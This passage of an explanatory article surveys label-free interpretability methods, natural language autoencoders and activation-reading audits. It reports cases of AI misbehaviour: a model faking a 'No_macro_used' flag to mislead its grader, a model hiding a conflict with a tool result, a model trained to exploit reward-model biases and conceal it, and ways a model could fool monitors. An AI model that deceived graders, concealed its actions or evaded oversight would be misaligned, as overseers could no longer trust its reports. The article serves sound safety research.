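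If anything, these scores overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues used the answer key to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". They also chose the layer on which CCS worked best for ordinary maths problems. In a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they say that unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data, partly because of features such as length.

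### Questions without a factual answer

If the engineers can't judge the payment code, they probably can't tell whether the model can. A useful method would give a middling score when the model doesn't know. This matters most when mistakes can't be undone, because a bank that knew the model was unsure could hold back the release or ask for help.

Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing maths solutions with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones, and scores in between for the political claims, which have no factual answer. If $G$ stands for the scores on maths and $P$ for those on politics, their measure of success was

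$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the average scores. The measure approaches 100% when the maths scores spread widely and the political scores all sit near the middle of them. It is 50% when the two sets of scores look the same.

Every unsupervised, easy-to-hard and combined method stayed below 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect maths with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores varied two-thirds as much as the maths scores. Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics, partly because the test combined two very different kinds of question, which real data would rarely do. The test's design is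 a weaker explanation for bootstrapping's overconfidence. Each round of bootstrapping treats the model's guesses as correct examples, so the model can easily come to apply a slight leaning to every answer.

### How a failure could stay hidden

Canavan and colleagues take these results as a warning about how people choose methods. Label-free methods are most useful where nobody knows the answers, so nobody can measure their accuracy there. Researchers have to test them on something else, such as school maths, and a method that does very well on that can still do badly in use. If a company relied on such a method to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice, the method could fail without anyone knowing until something went catastrophically wrong.

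The bank could easily end up in this position. Suppose bootstrapped verdicts agree with the engineers on 97% of small changes, and the bank then uses the method on payment rewrites, where the method's verdicts only follow the test report. Every rewrite still gets a confident verdict. The staff might notice that the verdicts always match the test report, but good verdicts would nearly always match it too, because most code that passes the tests is sound. The staff would first see the difference when a faulty rewrite passed the tests.

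Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on data with the same difficulties as the intended use. The bank could copy some large changes and plant faults in them that its tests miss. Good results would make a silent failure less likely, though the researchers caution that real tasks may contain difficulties their own datasets lack.

Their tests left out some methods that might do better, such as fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used to get their main results from ICM's labels, and consistency conditions stricter than those of CCS and bootstrapping. They also worked with pretrained models and did not study models that deliberately interfere. Bootstrapping and ICM seem particularly vulnerable to interference because they work from the model's own answers. A model could hide the double payment just by giving the same false answer each time.

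## Turning activations into written explanations without labels

CCS, internal coherence maximisation and ordinary probes can give the bank a verdict of "sound" or "faulty", or a score in between, on a question somebody chose in advance. But the bank also wants to know why its model approved the payment rewrite, and nobody can list the possible reasons beforehand. The reason might be the test report, the programmer's name, or something no one at the bank has thought of. A method that described activations in ordinary sentences could in principle report any of these.

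One way to get such sentences is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues call the result an activation oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the training data. A user asks a model to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers record an activation from later in the conversation and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user. They know the right answer because the user's request determined it.

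An activation oracle is supervised, so researchers can train it only on activations whose content they already know. The bank could teach an oracle to recognise which programming language a change uses. But it has no known examples of reliance on test reports, so it would have to hope that the oracle's training carried over to that question.

The question can also give the oracle a hint. If the bank asks whether the model relied on the test report, an oracle could plausibly answer "yes" even if it gets nothing useful from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

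Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. These learn to describe an activation in writing by checking whether the activation can be rebuilt from the description. They need neither a question nor a known answer.

### From an activation to a text and back

Suppose the bank wants to examine the activation $h$ at the token just before its model outputs "approve". The bank adapts two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with $h$ replacing the numbers for one of the prompt's tokens. It then writes a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from and estimates $h$ from $z$.

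The reconstructor never sees the payment code or the original activation. If its estimate is closer to $h$ than a standard guess would be, the text must have carried some information about $h$. Training therefore tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate and the average runs over many activations and the texts written about them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the texts as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. Nobody marks any text as right or wrong.

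Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the text and gives the average every time. If that system had an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

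Training doesn't work if the verbaliser and reconstructor start as exact copies of the model, because the verbaliser has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both a warm start, using ordinary texts cut off at random points and summarised by Claude Opus 4.5. They trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the autoencoders in the study. The gains were roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further improvement took much longer than the last.

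The warm start introduces some supervision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 only the text, so its summaries are not labels for what the activations contain. But they instructed it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text stopped, and the verbaliser learned to write the same way. They accept that this introduces unknown biases. If Opus 4.5 tends to write that a model approving code has examined it, the bank's verbaliser could learn to do the same.

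The warm start also helps keep the texts readable, which the squared error does not reward. In early experiments without it, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their FVE went up, which meant the text was passing information to the reconstructor in a form no person could follow. A penalty for moving too far from the style of the warm start also guards against this. To check the finished autoencoders for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in what the texts mean.

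### Three cases from audits of Claude

Anthropic used the autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation about suicide and self-harm, the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to explain this, because the verbaliser's texts referred to Russian at earlier tokens, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each, the texts named the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

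This pattern suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated some training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The result is impressive because the texts led to a prediction about the training data that anyone with the data could check. Only retraining without those examples would show for certain that they caused the behaviour. An activation oracle might have struggled here, since nobody would have thought to ask whether the model had classed an English speaker as a native Russian speaker.

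Another case is closer to the bank's problem. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the verbaliser's texts, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, the kind of trace that Anthropic had earlier used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. The graph showed features for a number ending in 91 while the model was still processing the question. The model's final answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The bank needs this kind of account because it shows which of two sources influenced the output more. The verbaliser's texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token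 where the model gave the conflicting answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive.

The most troubling case comes from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable in its program called "No_macro_used" to "True". It gave no reason for this in its written output. The verbaliser's texts described the model as thinking about whoever would grade the work and treating the variable as a way to mislead them.

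The evidence for this reading is weaker because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support it with an experiment on another model, not a separate check of the same transcript. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbaliser's texts did. The researchers edited those texts to say that even numbers were penalised, then passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They took the difference between the two results as a direction and added it to the model's activations at a single token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did.

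So a model can respond to a reward that it never mentions, and in this case the texts had picked up something that affected its choice. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The result also provides little evidence about what Mythos Preview was doing with its variable. An untrue label on a program is suspicious regardless of the texts, but the claim that the model meant to fool a grader rests mostly on them.

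### Invented details

The verbaliser's explanations often include invented details. One described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims that could be checked against the original text.

The researchers found that the verbaliser's broad claims were more reliable than its specific ones. For example, a claim that a text concerned a Korean dynasty was more likely to be right than a claim that it named a particular king or contained a particular quotation. Even false claims were usually related to the text's subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and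 put little weight on any one detail.

For the bank, a theme such as "the tests passed" would be worth following up if it recurred over dozens of tokens. A statement that a certain function checks for duplicate payments would be worth much less, and an engineer would have to check it against the code. There is no similar way to check whether the model approved the code because of the tests, and the error rate for claims about the text may not hold for claims about the model's reasons.

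The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though a false statement about an activation should make the activation harder to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how individual claims affect reconstruction by deleting them one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much for reconstruction to be a reliable check on single claims.

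Part of the reason may be that a false claim can still help the reconstructor. The name of the wrong Korean king indicates that the text is about Korean history, which moves the reconstructor's estimate in the right direction. The name of any king from the same dynasty would help about as much.

### Better reconstruction with more false claims

The results look worse in smaller, openly available models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. As the FVE rose, another language model could answer more questions about the original passage from the explanations, but unsupported claims and badly written sentences also became more common. The correlation between the FVE and a combined index of these two faults was between 0.78 and 0.96.

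Lek and colleagues also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The original passages contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. For example, one passage gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description from the released autoencoder for a Qwen model, or from a rerun of it, gave three wrong names. Yet a reader model given only the descriptions picked the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

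These error rates may include some correct claims. A language model did the judging, and it counted a claim as unsupported if the passage neither stated nor implied it, which could include a correct claim about what the model being explained was planning to write next. Still, some of the errors were invented names, and with an error rate this high, the bank couldn't treat any sentence as a finding by itself.

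Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared error. Activations here are scaled to length 1, and so are the estimates. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that a text $z$ could describe, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

so the reward depends on the text only through that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four is zero, and the error is 2. Now suppose the text says that the activation is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the error remains 2 and the text earns nothing for being informative.

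Their proposed repair, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the text,

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of it there is. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between "right" and "up", a text that says "horizontal" settles which one is correct, and the verbaliser gets credit for it. The full reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise.

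Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while making a smaller share of unsupported claims than the standard method. The share fell from 84% to 72% for the Qwen model, from 78% to 61% for Google's Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, a Swiss model. The writing also improved, but most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues note that explanations are still rewarded for helping to predict the activation, which does not guarantee a true account of how the model works.

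### Claims that the score never tests

The reconstruction may not depend on most details at all. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), an audit of the released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, the method was to change one claim in a text to a false alternative and measure how much worse the reconstruction became:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\lnot c})$$

Here $r$ is a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reconstruction, $z$ is the original text and $z_{\lnot c}$ is the text with claim $c$ changed. The texts scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the score when Dingeto changed them. Paraphrasing a text lowered its score only a little, while hiding its content words lowered it drastically, so most of the information seems to be in the general subject.

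The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a certain topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Many of the details may also be hard to find in the activation, since probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. If so, a verbaliser that has learned to write in confident detail would have to get its details from somewhere else.

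Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial settings, where a program generated every story from a template and the truth of each claim was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes that relied on false wording for the reconstruction. For example, the verbaliser might write "red" whenever the goods in a story were cheap, and the reconstructor might learn to take "red" to mean "cheap". When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor trained separately, the coded words lost most of their effect, while true statements kept theirs.

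This is in tension with the earlier finding of little hidden information in the Claude autoencoders, though both can be true because Dingeto's models were tiny and trained on very simple text. But paraphrasing or translating a description might not break such a code, because if "red" can stand for "cheap", so can "rouge". A better test is to swap in an independent reconstructor, which Anthropic could do with larger models.

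Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study instead of the verbaliser. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the model during training and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$ measures how badly the classifiers identify some chosen content, and $w$ sets the balance. This pushes the model to store that content where a linear probe can find it. In the artificial settings, new verbalisers then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

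Results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Probes could find the chosen content reliably, but only 44% of the words that a new verbaliser listed as present in the text were actually there, compared with 6% for a verbaliser trained on an ordinary version of the model. Dingeto concludes that people should check a verbaliser's descriptions against the probe. In one test, an adversary inserted false words into the descriptions, chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model scored 0.51, close to chance.

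RECAP helps only with content that somebody selects in advance and can label. Dingeto chose words that did or did not appear in the text, which a program can check automatically, but the bank has no labels for whether payment code is sound. The bank would also have to retrain its model, and the retrained model might store information without using it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

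### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a more basic objection that would apply even if every detail about the input were correct. They argue that a text must identify an activation for the activation to be rebuilt from it, but can do so without correctly describing what the activation does.

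Suppose the verbaliser writes, "This is a review of payment code with a passing test report, and the model is approving it because the tests passed." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to produce a good estimate. If so, the bank could delete the second half, or change the reason to "because it traced every payment", and the score would hardly change. Any change would occur because the new words point to a slightly different region of activation space. The score depends on how close the estimate is to $h$, and an explanation with a false reason can produce an estimate as close as one with the true reason.

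Šekrst and Geld contrast this with testing by intervention. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their trace suggested that the model first reached "Texas" and then "Austin". They replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would have failed that test. The phrase "the Lone Star State" also refers to Texas, but it does not explain what part Texas played in the answer.

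They also cite the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims. False claims on the right subject helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the score measures closeness. All the claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about the model's reasons.

Words about reasons do seem to matter, since changing "rewarded" to "penalised" altered the reconstruction enough to change which numbers Opus 4.6 chose. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but say that the evidence for the explanation came from the intervention's effect on the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the result reveals a belief. The added direction may have worked like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers lose points, and a belief, an instruction and a mere tendency to give even numbers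 could all respond in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the texts as hypotheses and recommend checking them by other means, as they did for the Russian replies and the rigged tool. They do not claim that a good reconstruction proves an explanation. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound but hardest to follow where it is most needed. For instance, the texts sometimes suggest that a model suspects it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this. Such suggestions become less frequent when researchers make the test more realistic, but this could also be because the activation only represents how artificial the prompt looks. If a model has a hidden goal, researchers have no record of it to compare with the text.

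The objection is right about the score and corrects a natural misreading of the method, but it is less of a problem when the method is used for discovery. The rigged tool was an ordinary failure in a model nearing release, and the researchers could still check the proposed reason with an attribution graph. The bank could do something similar without knowing its model's true reason in advance.

Šekrst and Geld propose that an auditor edit the part of the text that gives a reason, then pass the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If the estimated activations don't change, the score doesn't support that part, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If they do change, the auditor adds the difference between the two estimates to the model's activations and checks whether the model's behavior matches the edited text. The bank might change "the tests passed" to "the tests failed"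 and see whether the approval becomes a rejection. A rejection would be good evidence that the activation influences the decision through something like the test result, though it wouldn't rule out that the model had also traced the payments.

They also recommend listing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, so that readers can tell which ones the score supports. They further recommend publishing the error rate for claims that people can check, and treating it as the minimum to expect for claims that people can't check. Given the figures for open models, readers would then assume that most stated reasons are wrong until other evidence supports them.

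### Use of activation readers by December 2026

The computation these autoencoders require limits where they can be used. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. After training, the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. The transcript of the payment rewrite would be several hundred thousand tokens long, so the bank would have to choose a few places to look, such as the end of the test report and the moment before the approval. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer of the network.

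The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method that uses no labels, is much simpler to apply. A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each number at one stage of a calculation would affect each number at a later stage. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed linear map per layer. This map turns an activation into a list of words that the model may be representing. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, summarises the main finding as a small "workspace" of concepts that the model can put into words and uses to reason through problems that take several steps.

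In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so the new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate map for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In the team's tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. A linear map has less capacity to add made-up details than a verbaliser, which is a whole language model and can fill gaps with plausible guesses. But the lens produces a list of words, such as "tests", "passed" and "approve", and the bank has to work out how they are connected.

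Anthropic's interpretability team has reorganised much of its work around uses like these. Lindsey says the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the growing number of investigations into real misbehaviour by models, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

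Some of Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that turn activations into text, and the tools' error rates are consistent with Lindsey's caution about relying on such monitors. A monitor that flags transcripts for people to investigate can be useful even if many of the details in its output are false. If the bank's monitor repeatedly mentioned the test report and never mentioned tracing, that would be a good reason to hold the release and run further experiments.

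## Testing a reading of a model when there is no answer key

Suppose the bank holds back the payment rewrite because the verbaliser's texts keep mentioning the test report. The managers waiting for the release will want to know how often such readings are right. Normally the bank would run the method on cases where it knew the model's reason and count the mistakes. But it has no such cases, which is why it chose a method that needs no labels. Without some other check, the method could give wrong readings without anyone noticing.

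Researchers can check a reading indirectly. They can build a model whose secret they know and see whether the reading reveals it, change a model's circumstances and see whether the reading changes as it should, edit the reading and see whether the model behaves differently, or compare methods that are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

### Models with a planted secret

The simplest test models hide a single word. Cywiński and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used 80 of them, 20 for each of four open models, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They gave the same neutral prompt to a secret-keeping model and to the original model, subtracted the original's activations from the secret-keeper's, and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions contained the secret word for most of the models,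 although no prompt mentioned it. The most informative tokens came before the user's question, so the word could be read before the model had generated anything.

This result is fairly clean because the verbalisers came from the original models and had never learned the secrets. The researchers also checked how often the texts about each model named the other models' words. The verbaliser often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for all the models, so mentioning those words for the models that did hide them was weak evidence. The bank would need the same check. Every review by its model includes a test report, so a verbaliser might mention the tests even if the model hadn't relied on them.

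Blasi Núñez and colleagues then gave the verbaliser extra training on six models whose words they knew. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, mentions of the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% in seven models held out of the training, while mentions of wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, mentions of the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Labels from staged cases can therefore improve a method that started without any, but the size of the gain depends on the model.

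Finding a general tendency was harder than finding a word. On three models trained to give harmful advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, an auditing agent that used the autoencoder scored 2.67 out of 5 on average. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, while agents using two other methods of reading activations scored 3.18 and 3.55. The verbaliser's texts typically opened with the genre of the writing and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the agent treated the genre as the main finding.

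A hidden motive is closer to what the bank is looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted one in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

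Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, audit this one. The auditor won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features without using labels. It revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive that connected them. In earlier audits of the same model, sparse autoencoders had helped only when researchers trained them on the documents that had planted the motive.

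The improvement is large, but about six audits in seven still failed. If the bank ran ten independent audits with a 12% chance of success each, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 0.72$$

It would then probably have one correct report among nine wrong ones, and would have to test the competing explanations some other way.

The verbaliser might also have mentioned the Oxford study from memory, because the researchers started it from a copy of the test model, whose weights contained the study. One piece of evidence against this is that verbalisers for a later layer didn't mention reward models at all, though they presumably had the same memory. They did mention specific biases, so an auditor who had picked that layer would have found the biases but missed the motive behind them. This is a reason not to be reassured when a verbaliser doesn't mention something.

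Researchers can also use secrets that nobody planted. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) covers facts that help a model predict text but that it reports badly when asked. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was asked for a blogger's age group, the period in which an author wrote a book, and an essay writer's native language, with 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from a verbaliser's descriptions of its activations than from the text. This test works only on models that are bad at reporting such facts. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

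Bazzani and Mossing tracked these scores and several others while the autoencoders trained. Every score improved greatly over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less useful for dating books and less often described a plausible method behind the model's answers to maths problems. Without known answers, the bank would have only the reconstruction score and would probably train for too long.

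Where labels exist, using them usually still works better. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, built detectors from single neurons, which are units that each add a fixed list of numbers to the activations, scaled by how active the unit is. They chose each neuron by looking at the passages that activated it most and at the words the Jacobian lens associated with what it added. The detectors, which needed no labels or extra training, generally found harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

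These neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, because the researchers could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Such neurons are easier to interpret than one might expect. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

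Planted secrets are limited as evidence because the narrow, intensive training researchers use to plant them probably leaves a stronger trace than a habit that develops over months of ordinary training. Comparing a model with its original also requires a version from before the problem arose. If the bank's model learned to trust test reports early in its training, both versions would have the habit, and subtracting one from the other would not reveal it.

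### Changing the model's circumstances

Nobody planted Claude Opus 4.6's suspicions that it was being tested, so there is no record of when it had them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead looked for changes that should make such a suspicion more or less likely, and checked whether their readings of the model changed accordingly.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. A grading model then checked the descriptions for references to being tested. If it found one at any of the 50 tokens, they counted the model as aware of being tested in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 of the descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

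They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. It flagged few conversations involving harmful requests, which superficially resemble safety tests, so dangerous subjects alone probably don't explain the flags.

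Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough measure of false alarms. Ten of the 16 tests had flag rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. But with two flags in 50 sessions, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, so false alarms alone could put a test above 5%. The two flags also show that the texts can mention testing because it is the topic of the conversation, when the model may not suspect that it is being tested.

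The researchers then took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt saying that it was being tested and those for a similar prompt that didn't say so. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised the share of flagged transcripts in all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. This shows that the verbaliser responds to information about testing in the activations. It is weaker evidence about whether the model believed it was being tested, because the researchers had added the information themselves, and a verbaliser might report it whether or not the model believed it.

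Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in a laboratory and wanted to identify it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, though several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. Rewriting the prompts just as heavily without making them more realistic would be a useful further control.

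Together these results make a decent case that the readings track something related to suspicion, since an explanation that fits one of the changes often fits the others less well. They say little about how strong the suspicion is. If each token independently has a chance $q$ of a flag, the chance that the method flags the transcript is

$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

so the 26% for SWE-bench Verified could come from flags on only about 0.6% of tokens. Checking 500 tokens instead of 50 would raise the figure without any change in the model. The method also misses cases. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbaliser's texts indicated it, and even tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

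### Labels for reasons

The bank cares more about the reason for an approval than about suspicion, and changing the circumstances can reveal a reason more directly. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they repeated that question without the square. If the model now answered correctly, the square had caused the error, but if it gave the same wrong answer, it had probably just been confused.

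This procedure labels the reason behind an answer, which an ordinary answer key can't do. The researchers collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and asked a judge to tell the kinds apart using the verbaliser's description of the activation at the last square. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier tested only whether the descriptions correctly reported which answers had squares, which is a fact about the prompt. The new test concerns what the model would have done with a different prompt.

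The judge's scores improved early in the autoencoder's training and then stopped improving. A redesigned autoencoder that took activations from many layers didn't improve them either, though it did better on most other tests. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result for behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers tested claims that some feature of a prompt was driving a model's behaviour by editing the prompt. They then had another model predict which edits would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve on predictions made from the transcript alone. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for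 the tools, but this didn't help either.

The same kinds of tool had clearly helped in audits of narrowly trained test models, probably because a planted secret is absent from the transcript, so reading it from the activations gives new information. In ordinary cases, the tools almost always described both the feature and the behaviour, but the transcript already contained both. Among the claims where editing the prompt did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's texts explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6%. Texts that mention both the test report and the approval might therefore tell the bank's staff nothing they couldn't get from the transcript.

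### Editing an explanation

An intervention tests more directly whether something in the activations affects behaviour. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a verbaliser's text from $z$ to $z'$, they altered the model's activation $h$ as follows:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change relative to the size of the activation.

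In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's text suggested the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. With a strong enough $\alpha$, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

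The edited text contained the word "mouse", so adding the direction may have only made the model more likely to produce that word anywhere, without changing any plan. The edit that changed "reward" to "penalty" is less open to this explanation, because it made odd numbers more common without telling the model to choose them. The model still gave a number every time, so the intervention hadn't simply broken it.

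The comparison with a random direction in that experiment is essential, because a large enough push in any direction can change what a model does. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden triggers in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a direction built from the questions in Anthropic's work on catching such models with simple probes, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a hidden trigger wouldn't know what it was. A direction that detects a behaviour well may therefore be useless for controlling it.

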